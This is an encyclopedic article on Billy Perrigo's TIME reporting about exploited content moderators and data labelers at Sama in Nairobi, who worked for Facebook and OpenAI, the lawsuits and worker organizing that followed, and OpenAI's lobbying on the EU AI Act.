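# Billy Perrigo's Reporting on AI Companies for TIME

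## Perrigo's work at TIME and the 2022 investigation of Facebook's moderators

Billy Perrigo is a London-based correspondent for TIME, the American news magazine. He reports on the companies building advanced artificial intelligence and is best known for stories about the low-paid workers they depend on. The first to draw wide attention was *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (2022), about workers in Nairobi who removed violent and abusive posts from Facebook. In 2023 he published investigations of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

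Perrigo covers "the companies reshaping our world in strange and unexpected ways", according to his TIME author page (*Billy Perrigo*). His stories from the first half of 2026 include one about a visit to a data center above the Arctic Circle and another about a lunch that a robot partly assembled. In an August 31 staff memo announcing an expansion of AI coverage, TIME's editors identified Perrigo in London and Andrew Chow in Washington as the two established correspondents on the beat (TIME, 2026).

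### Data labeling, content moderation and Sama

Data labelers are paid to attach categories to text or images so that an AI system can learn from them. A labeler might outline the pedestrians in a street photograph, or sort sentences by whether they contain a threat. Content moderators review what users post on a platform and remove what breaks its rules. In practice the two jobs are much alike, because in both a person looks at an item, picks a category and goes on to the next.

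Technology companies contract out much of their content moderation. In early 2022 Facebook used more than 15,000 moderators around the world, most of them employed by other firms. One reason is cost, since moderators in Kenya, India or the Philippines earn far less than those in the United States or Europe. Facebook's parent company, Meta, gives a different reason, saying that sites in many countries allow it to answer reports at any hour and find native speakers who understand local politics. Outsourcing also has a legal effect. The Institute for Human Rights and Business argues in *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* that chains of subcontractors put distance between a platform and the conditions in which people work for it.

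Sama is the San Francisco outsourcing company whose Nairobi staff moderated content for Facebook and labeled data for OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit called Samasource and became a business under its present name in early 2021. Its executives often said that the best way to help poor countries was to "give work, not aid", and the company claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Google, Microsoft and Walmart were among its labeling clients. Criddle and Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama* that Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data. Within two years, staff in Nairobi were also reviewing content that showed beheadings and child abuse. Sama's website did not mention Facebook as a client.

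### What Perrigo found in Nairobi

Perrigo published his investigation on February 14, 2022. He had interviewed more than a dozen current and former Sama employees and read hundreds of pages of documents, including company emails, payslips and contracts. Most of the workers spoke anonymously because they feared legal consequences. Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama had fired in 2019, let TIME use his name and photograph. Nearly 200 people worked in the Sama office, which had handled Facebook moderation for all of Sub-Saharan Africa since 2019.

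The payslips showed that recruits from abroad earned about 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($528) a month before tax, including a relocation bonus. Perrigo put their take-home wage at roughly $2.20 an hour, based on a 45-hour week. Kenyan staff, who got no bonus, took home about $1.46 an hour. Sama replied that it paid its moderators three times the Kenyan minimum wage, and that a pay audit had found salaries were double the region's living wage. In 2021, three MIT researchers had similarly found average pay of about 2.5 times the minimum wage, including benefits.

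Both sets of figures can be right, because Sama compared its wages with others in Kenya, whereas Perrigo compared them with what Facebook's moderators earned elsewhere. His sources complained that their pay covered living costs but left nothing to save. The accounts do conflict on working hours. Sama said that it capped moderators' hours at 37 a week, but a 2019 contract that Perrigo reviewed allowed up to 45 without extra pay. At 37 hours, the foreign recruits' hourly pay would be nearly $2.70 instead of $2.20.

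For this money the moderators watched murders, rapes, suicides and the sexual abuse of children. Several told Perrigo that nobody had warned them. Two had answered advertisements for "call center agents", and Motaung said he learned what he would be viewing only after he had moved to Kenya and signed a non-disclosure agreement. At least two moderators resigned after doctors diagnosed them with conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Sama employed wellness counselors, but one former counselor said managers regularly refused moderators' requests for breaks because of the effect on productivity.

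Sama expected moderators to average about 50 seconds per decision, regardless of the video's length, and employees said the target could drop to 36 seconds or rise to 70 depending on workload. An average of 50 seconds would mean nearly 580 items in eight hours. Team leaders also checked whether each moderator made the correct decision at least 84% of the time. Yet Ellen Silver, a Facebook vice president, had written in 2018 that the company did not require reviewers to handle a set number of posts and encouraged them to take the time they needed. A Meta spokesperson told Perrigo that the company still asked contractors to do so. Sama did not answer his questions about targets.

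He also obtained Facebook guidelines that let moderators approve a video after watching only its first 15 seconds if the title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor Facebook's software had flagged a particular moment. Perrigo suggested that this might explain why incitement stayed online during Ethiopia's civil war. His main example was a two-hour video in which a man speaking Amharic made a coded call for ethnic cleansing. It remained up for at least three months after an Ethiopian digital rights group reported it to Facebook. The video is limited evidence that the 15-second rule was responsible, because a slow response to complaints would explain the delay just as well.

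### The dispute over the 2019 strike threat

Sama disputed the story's account of labor organizing most directly. According to the workers, Motaung and his colleagues started a WhatsApp group in July 2019 that soon had more than 100 members. They called themselves the Alliance and drew up a petition whose demands included doubling everyone's pay. They would strike if management did not engage within seven days. Two executives flew in from San Francisco. Three participants told Perrigo that, in private meetings, one of the executives made them choose between leaving the Alliance and losing their jobs. Signatories withdrew, and the deadline passed without a strike or a raise.

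Sama suspended Motaung, then fired him in a letter dated August 20, 2019. The letter accused him of acts that "could amount to bullying, harassment and coercion" and that had put the company's relationship with its client "at great risk". Motaung called the bullying accusation ridiculous and said he had been preparing the papers to register a union when the letter came. He then lost his work permit and had three weeks to leave Kenya.

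"There never was a strike or labor action," Sama told TIME. Two days after publication it posted a longer rebuttal, "What TIME got wrong", complaining of "false and misleading characterizations". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, republished the rebuttal as *Facebook's contractor's response to allegations of low pay & poor working conditions* (2022). Foxglove, a London legal group that supports Motaung, replied in *Sama's response to TIME's exposé on Facebook moderators* (2022) that the company had denied almost none of his charges, and that TIME had reported only a threatened strike. Foxglove was preparing a case against Sama and was hardly neutral, but the article does report only a threatened strike. Sama's own letter also cited Motaung's leading role in the Alliance. Whether he coerced anyone remains in dispute.

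The day after publication, TIME corrected the article to say that Sama had offered its staff COVID-19 vaccines and that workers had to pay toward home-office furniture only if they wanted something other than the basic option. The correction did not change the reporting on pay, targets or Motaung's dismissal.

### Consequences in Kenya, 2022 to 2026

In a follow-up to his investigation, Perrigo reported that Facebook's moderators in Kenya were to receive a pay rise. The Orwell Foundation's page *Billy Perrigo* lists both reports among the works it shortlisted for the 2022 Orwell Prize, a British award for political writing, along with a Twitter thread about the investigation and an earlier story on WhatsApp moderators who alleged pay discrimination.

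On May 10, 2022, Motaung sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi's Employment and Labour Relations Court. Foxglove had told Sama before the article was published that it was preparing legal action, so the article alone did not prompt the lawsuit. According to the case summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, Motaung claims that misleading job advertisements led to forced labor and that bringing recruits to Kenya under false pretenses amounted to human trafficking. He also alleges union busting. He wants compensation for current and former Sama employees, and wants outsourced moderators to get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own staff.

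Sama called the allegations "inaccurate and disappointing". Meta asked the court to drop it from the case, arguing that it is not registered in Kenya and never employed Motaung. His lawyers answer that Sama acted as Meta's agent because Sama's staff worked inside Facebook's systems and Meta's software tracked their productivity. If the judges accept that argument, platforms could have legal duties to moderators employed by their contractors.

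In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content. It cut about 200 jobs, or 3% of its staff, to improve efficiency, but continued labeling data for Meta, according to Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa*. That March, 43 moderators brought a second case, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026). The NZ Herald reported that the group later grew to 184. The moderators allege wrongful dismissal and accuse Meta of telling its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire people from Sama.

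In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, formed the union that Motaung had tried to found. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes it as Africa's first union of content moderators. Meta could still move the work away from Nairobi, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the Guardian later found about 150 people moderating for Meta in Accra, Ghana, through the French company Teleperformance. Conditions there were reportedly worse in almost every way, according to the Centre's summary of their reporting.

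Kenyan courts have so far rejected Meta's argument that they have no power over it. The labor court did so in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both moderators' cases in September 2024. Neither case has produced a judgment on working conditions. Settlement talks failed in late 2023, and a ruling due in February 2026 was postponed without a new date, Zeale reported. In a separate case over content left on Facebook, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. The father of one of the Ethiopians was shot dead after posts singled him out. The High Court set a hearing for November 12, 2026 on whether the petitioners may add evidence, according to Gathimba's *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026). By then 30 former moderators had also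 sued for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

Sama may no longer exist by the time the lawsuits are decided. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). On November 9 Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported, citing a letter to creditors, that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits, though losing the Meta contract must have hurt it too. If Sama were bankrupt or dissolved, Meta's liability would matter more to the moderators. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported later in November that The Oversight Lab, an African human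 rights group, was calling for compensation and for investigations of the companies involved.

### The 2026 study of moderators' mental health

Perrigo returned to the subject in March 2026 with a report on new research, which found that African moderators had worse mental health than moderators elsewhere. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey with interviews and looked for causes in how companies organize the work as well as in the images moderators see. That distinction matters for the lawsuits because employers control pay, targets and breaks, while disturbing material is part of the job everywhere.

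One of the researchers, Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, had worked as a moderator. In *Content moderation* (2024), a collection of African moderators' accounts, Gebrekidan describes being recruited through Sama in March 2021. Such experience helps researchers ask better questions and reach workers who distrust outsiders, but it also gives an author a personal stake in the findings. The comparison with other countries relies on moderators' self-reports. It can show a gap in mental health, but not how much of that gap comes from any one working condition.

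### Perrigo on his sources and on AI coverage

Perrigo described his methods in *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), an interview with the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR). For the Facebook story he worked with the Signals Network, a group that protects whistleblowers. The group put Motaung in touch with a therapist, who gave him his first formal diagnosis of PTSD. Perrigo granted anonymity to every other source who asked for it. He thinks non-disclosure agreements often have less legal force than employers imply, but he does not dismiss workers' fear of them, because workers have much less money and power than their employers. Some workers talked to him because they felt they had little left to lose. He also sought sources publicly by including his email address in the 2022 article and asking moderators at Sama and elsewhere to write to him.

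Perrigo thinks the usual picture of AI leaves out the labor. He told CJR that Silicon Valley presents its technology as "shiny and clean", but that this picture "quickly falls apart" once a reporter follows the supply chain, whether of raw materials or of data. He added that others had reported on moderators before him. He also did not expect automation to settle the matter. OpenAI had just published research suggesting that its GPT-4 model could moderate content about as well as a person, which would spare moderators the trauma but also put them out of work.

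Perrigo did not attribute any of this to malice at Facebook or OpenAI. In his view, incentives often matter more than intentions, so a reporter should ask what pressures a company is under and what structures it has built to resist them. The Facebook story led him to OpenAI, because he learned after publication that OpenAI had also been a client of Sama.

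## January 2023: the Kenyan workers who labeled text for OpenAI

Perrigo was still reporting on Sama's work for OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gained a million users within a week. On January 18, 2023, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that Sama employees in Kenya had spent months sorting descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT.

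### What the labels were for

ChatGPT's predecessor, GPT-3, was trained on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet. Some of that text was violent, sexist or racist, and so were some of GPT-3's answers. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training data by hand, so OpenAI built a toxicity classifier, an AI model trained on labeled examples to detect violent, hateful or sexual text. Facebook already used similar software.

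In November 2021, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages. A worker read each passage and chose its category. OpenAI used these labels to train a classifier to categorize new text. It could then use the classifier to check ChatGPT's answers before they reached the user and to remove toxic text from future models' training data.

In August 2022, about six months after Sama decided to wind down the work in Nairobi, OpenAI's researchers published a paper describing how they built such a classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) divides undesired text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories for severity. The researchers replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight outputs, one for each of the five categories and three for the most severe subcategories. Instead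 of writing text, the model scores how likely a passage is to belong in each category, and a developer can block passages that score above a chosen threshold. The researchers did not name their labeling contractors, so the paper does not show whether the Nairobi labels trained this model.

Finding examples was much of the difficulty. Only 0.017% of the user prompts the researchers sampled contained hateful threats, so labeling prompts at random would have wasted nearly all the effort. Instead, they had an early version of the classifier score a large pool of text, then sent labelers some random passages, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. About 40% of the passages chosen this way received at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. The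 method saves labor, but it gives labelers roughly twelve times as much disturbing text per hundred passages. For rare categories, the researchers had GPT-3 write examples, which people also had to label.

Vague instructions were another problem because they led to inconsistent labels, which make the model less reliable. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to settle borderline cases. Perrigo found one such case in the Sama documents. In March 2022, a labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character's consent became ambiguous partway through. The document contains no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment.

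Some later coverage confused this work with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's answers and training steers the chatbot toward the answers they prefer. AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass* describes such ratings as a way to fine-tune a chatbot that has already processed huge amounts of text. Sama's workers labeled text to train a separate model to recognize abuse. This required disturbing material because a toxicity classifier has to learn from examples of what it is meant to catch, whereas people can rate a chatbot's answers about cooking or tax without reading anything disturbing.

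### The contracts and the pay

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Roughly three dozen people were involved, so the evidence on contracts and pay is stronger than the evidence on how the whole group experienced the work.

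OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama split the workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* reports the same $12.50 rate, based on documents seen by 60 Minutes. Sama said the fee also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, so the gap between the two rates does not measure Sama's profit.

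Most of the workers were "agents", the most junior grade. Three employees told Perrigo that agents earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. Agents also got about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and commission if they met targets for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculated that an agent took home at least $1.32 an hour, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2 an hour.

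A rough calculation using assumed hours, not TIME's method, gives a similar figure. The salary and bonus come to $240, and four 45-hour weeks come to 180 hours, which makes about $1.33 an hour before tax and commission. An average month is slightly longer than four weeks, and at 195 hours the result would be $1.23. TIME's lowest figure does not look like an exaggeration of how little the workers earned.

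The companies disputed several of Perrigo's findings or gave different figures:

| Point | Workers and documents | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70, according to Sama |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $1.44 for agents; up to $2 for quality analysts | $1.46 to $3.74, according to Sama |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful, according to all four workers; two said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time, according to Sama |
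| Value of the contracts | About $200,000 when signed | About $150,000 over the partnership, according to OpenAI |

The last of these is hardly a contradiction, since both companies said OpenAI never paid the full $200,000 after the contracts ended early. Sama declined to say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

The disagreement over workload matters more. At 250 passages a shift, a worker would have had just over two minutes for each passage, compared with nearly eight minutes at 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most people need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. The higher pace would have been possible only if most passages were short or workers skimmed the long ones. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and left pay and mental health care to Sama.

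OpenAI also said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counseling, limited workers' exposure to explicit content and let them refuse any task without penalty. Markov and colleagues wrote in their paper that counselors vetted all labelers before they opted in. But one worker told Perrigo that Sama's managers had repeatedly denied requests for individual sessions. All four workers said the work had left them mentally scarred. One, who had recurring visions after reading a passage, called the work "torture".

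Perrigo told CJR that he at first struggled to see how text could do this, because the Facebook moderators he knew had worked with images and videos. A source explained that when you read the material every day for weeks, it "seeps into your brain".

### The image pilot and the end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under US law. The project appears to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI would not tell Perrigo what the images were for, beyond saying that labeling harmful images was necessary to make its tools safer. A billing document shows that Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. Some were listed as "C4", OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

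Sama said that the original agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after work had begun. Sama's East African team objected, and the company stopped the pilot and gave notice that it would end all its other OpenAI projects. It also dismissed employees who, it said, had not put the request through the proper checks.

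OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted C4 images. It first confirmed to Perrigo that it had received images that included the C4 category, but later said that it had not opened the files and could not confirm whether any belonged there. The billing document shows how the images were labeled, but it doesn't prove that the labels were correct.

Workers heard other reasons for the cancellation. In late February, Sama's human resources staff told them the company no longer wanted to expose them to such material. Four employees said managers had also told them that Perrigo's Facebook investigation, published on February 14, had prompted the decision. On February 17, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues on Slack: "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."

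The timing supports the workers' account, as do internal messages showing that executives were trying to contain the damage from the article. A Lufthansa subsidiary asked Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, and later stopped doing business with Sama. But Gonzalez gave no reason in the message, and the image pilot took place in the same month. A request for illegal images would be reason enough to drop a client. It would help to know when the East African team objected. If they did so before February 14, Sama had a serious problem with OpenAI before the article came out.

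Both explanations are probably partly true. The pilot explains why Sama broke with OpenAI suddenly, and the article helps explain why Sama also gave up text work it had accepted for three months. Perrigo has an interest in showing that his reporting had an effect, but he reported Sama's account at length alongside the workers'.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Most of the workers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

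### Was the pay normal for Nairobi?

Sama told 60 Minutes that it paid a fair wage for the region. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour when the OpenAI teams were working. Perrigo's figures for agents are below that, but they are after tax, and legal minimums normally apply to pay before tax. The rough estimate of $1.33 before tax is also below the minimum, though commission could have narrowed the gap. Sama's own lowest figure, $1.46 after tax, could have been slightly above the minimum before tax. The most junior workers therefore earned near a receptionist's minimum, which was low pay but not unusually low for the city.

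The comparison is less favorable to Sama when the work itself is considered, because its agents had to read about child abuse and receptionists do not. Sama accepted that such work deserved extra pay, and the explicit-content bonus made up 29% of an agent's combined salary and bonus. Without the bonus, an agent earned about 94 cents an hour, assuming the same hours. Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker, told CBS News that companies should not decide that $2 is enough just because the worker is Kenyan.

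The workers' reaction to the cancellation is the best evidence in Sama's favor. Managers said they wanted to protect the workers from harmful text. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one worker recalled. The job was evidently better than their alternatives, but that does not make the conditions acceptable, because people with few options will take jobs that harm them. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, told CBS News that companies could offer whatever pay and conditions they liked and still find someone to take the work.

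Perrigo supported OpenAI's decision to build the classifier. He told CJR that the company "was right to try and build those protections" and that the fault lay in how Sama had handled the work. On that view, the remedy was better pay and care for the workers. The cancellation ended their exposure to the material but also took away income.

### Named workers and the petition to parliament

Some of the labelers began speaking publicly in 2023. In *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, Kantrowitz (2023) interviewed Richard Mathenge, who had led a team on the OpenAI project, and Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on that team. Mathenge had been labeling images for self-driving cars before Sama moved him to the explicit text. Okinyi described insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and said the work had destroyed his family. Both men were also proud of making ChatGPT safer.

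Mathenge said the pay was about $1 an hour, and sometimes less, which is below Perrigo's range but close to the basic salary without the bonus. He also said a counselor eventually came but seemed unqualified and asked only simple questions. Kantrowitz wrongly describes the labeling as RLHF, but this does not affect what the two men said about their working conditions.

In July 2023 Mathenge, Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the team. Musau (2023) reported in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* that they wanted parliament to investigate Sama and other companies doing similar work for foreign technology firms, pass a law on outsourcing harmful work, and recognize exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. They said their temporary contracts had not adequately described the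 job, which would have kept them from properly weighing the risks before accepting it.

The petition said the workers had received no psychosocial support. Mathenge had earlier described a poor counselor, and Perrigo's sources described rare sessions, so the accounts agree only that the support was inadequate.

An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged "challenging work" and said the company had its own ethical and wellness standards for labelers, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*. The company did not answer the petition's specific claims about mental illness. In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Sama said it had not completed its "pilot project" with OpenAI. "Pilot project" is an odd term for a relationship that included three text contracts and several months of deliveries.

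In October 2025, two years after the petitioners sought legal protection, Kenya still had no law regulating data annotation, according to *New Report by AFP* (2025). Parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labor and human rights violations, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it.

### Data labelers' conditions in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence on what changed at Sama comes from Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project that scores companies on working conditions. Its researchers visited in 2023, at Sama's invitation, after the company had stopped working with explicit content. Fairwork (2023) found unpaid overtime, short contracts and a culture of fear. Sama first scored zero out of ten, then five after making or promising 24 changes.

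Fairwork (2025) lowered the score to three. Its researchers could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes, and this time they gave no credit for promises alone, so part of the drop may reflect stricter scoring. Sama refused to let them visit its offices or survey the whole company, so they recruited 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. The interviews can show that problems existed, but not how common they were.

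Some conditions had improved. Sama had stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software, had begun matching contracts to the length of projects, and had agreed to count compulsory meetings and wellness sessions as paid time. In August 2025 it raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month. Without adjusting for inflation, that is 47% more than the basic salary on the OpenAI project, but only about as much as an agent on that project had earned with the explicit-content bonus.

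Fairwork judged the new salary too low to support a worker with dependents, because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding them. Sama still offered no permanent contracts, and workers could wait unpaid between projects without knowing whether it would rehire them. Several workers said they were afraid to complain. The improvements may not last, now that Sama is winding down.

Labeling of explicit content continued in Kenya after Sama withdrew from it. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi workers' group, told AFP that labelers had to zoom in on the wounds of dead people and outline them for AI systems, without mental health support. Michael Geoffrey Asia, another leader of the association, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography before he quit with insomnia and PTSD, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Both accounts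 describe the kind of harm that Perrigo's sources reported, though neither involves OpenAI's 2021 project.

Pay also remained low across the industry. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reported on a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers that WageIndicator conducted with the association. Men had earned an average of 26,107 shillings from their main employer or platform in the previous month, and women 21,850. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover their estimated work and living costs. The sample was small and voluntary, and the survey took place during the 2026 layoffs at Sama. Nine in ten respondents said they were worried about their future.

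## OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2023, and later reporting on AI safety policy

On June 20, 2023, five months after his story about the Kenyan labelers, Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials to weaken the EU AI Act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spent the previous month touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation. Perrigo based the story on European Commission documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. TIME published the most important one, a seven-page White Paper by OpenAI, in full.

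### The Act's risk categories

The EU AI Act is the European Union's law on AI. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted it in 2024.

The Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components in products such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The duties for chatbots and image generators are lighter, mainly to make clear that people are dealing with AI. The Act adds no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

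A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Before the sale, it must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

These categories depend on what a system is for, so they are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers could place the duties on the company that built the model or on the company that used it for hiring. An automatic high-risk label would have placed them on OpenAI, however its customers used its models. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had already lobbied to place the duties on the companies that put a model to a high-risk use.

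### The meetings and the White Paper

Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that officials came away thinking OpenAI feared "overregulation", but that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

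OpenAI did so that September in the White Paper it sent to Commission and Council officials. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. OpenAI made four main requests.

OpenAI's most important suggestion concerned general-purpose AI. In June 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, had proposed exempting providers that told customers not to use their systems for high-risk purposes. A provider would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It suggested that a provider should keep the exemption if it ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps to prevent it.

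OpenAI also wanted Parliament to drop an amendment that would have classified AI systems as high-risk if they generated text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or realistic but misleading audio or video of real people. OpenAI said this could make both GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL-E, high-risk. The wording it quoted did not mention still images, so its concern about DALL-E is harder to understand. OpenAI proposed relying on the Act's transparency rules instead, and suggested that these could require providers to watermark content or be able to confirm that their system had generated it.

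Under the draft, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system required a new conformity assessment. OpenAI wanted an exception for changes that made a system safer, such as an update to keep up with new forms of hate speech. If a provider later had reason to think a change had caused harm, it would have to undo the change and get a new assessment before trying again. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the rule might not apply to OpenAI directly, but said the rule could slow high-risk applications built on its models.

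Finally, OpenAI asked for narrower high-risk categories in employment and education. One of its customers used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions, which might have counted as "advertising vacancies" under the draft. OpenAI wanted the category to cover decisions about whom to hire or promote, but not job descriptions that a person would review. It made the same argument about exam questions that teachers would select and edit.

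The last document describes a meeting on March 31, 2023, where OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", which means releasing models and adjusting them as people use them. OpenAI also said it could instruct its AI to refuse requests for information about making dangerous substances. Perrigo noted that researchers had already evaded such safeguards with carefully worded prompts.

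### Altman's public calls for regulation

On May 16, 2023, Altman asked the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses. Later that month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He then said the company had no plans to leave.

Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, read the White Paper for TIME and summarized it as "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when lawmakers proposed making them a legal minimum. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights said OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to hide its financial interest.

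OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022 and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. It said it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Leufer's summary is slightly unfair to OpenAI's proposal on general-purpose AI, which would have made misuse assessments and safeguards legal conditions of the exemption. Perrigo's article does not mention this proposal, though readers could find it in the published White Paper. The proposal's weakness is that OpenAI did not suggest that anyone outside the company check the assessments.

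Altman did not strictly contradict the White Paper either. A company can support licenses for the most powerful future systems and still think GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. The White Paper also predates ChatGPT by two months, so it does not show what OpenAI was asking for privately while Altman was on tour. But supporting regulation in general was easier for OpenAI than accepting particular duties. When it commented on a specific bill, most of its requests would have reduced the duties on itself or its customers. One exception was its support for a faster way to add newly discovered high-risk uses to the Act, though it also wanted removals to be easy.

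### Did the lobbying succeed?

Chander told TIME, "They got what they asked for." Perrigo wrote, more cautiously, that the lobbying "appears to have been a success". He reported that several of OpenAI's proposals had made it into the "final text", which Parliament approved on June 14, 2023. The same sentence of his article makes fairly clear that this text was Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council and not yet the law.

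Parliament had left out the amendment on human-looking content and did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. Instead, it proposed separate duties for providers of "foundation models", the draft's name for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. They would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category.

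These similarities do not prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft, Google and the US government also wanted lighter duties. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes an American position document from October 2022, which warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose AI providers would be "very burdensome" and sometimes impossible to meet. That August, Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, published an analysis that called one of the Council's proposals on general-purpose AI harmful.

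The White Paper is also evidence against giving OpenAI all the credit. The French draft already contained an exemption for general-purpose AI, and OpenAI mainly wanted to remove a limit on it. A statement from an official or lawmaker that the White Paper had changed the text would be better evidence of influence, but Perrigo did not report one. His documents show that OpenAI lobbied and what it wanted, but not how much difference the lobbying made.

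The Act as adopted in 2024 gave OpenAI much of what it had requested:

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose AI | No automatic high-risk status, but a new chapter of duties for general-purpose models |
| No high-risk label for content that passes as human-made | No such label; Article 50 requires disclosure and machine-readable marking |
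| Safety updates without a new conformity assessment | No general exception for safety updates; changes planned in the original assessment do not require a new one |
| Exemptions for low-risk uses in employment and education | Article 6(3) exempts some systems with no material influence on decisions |

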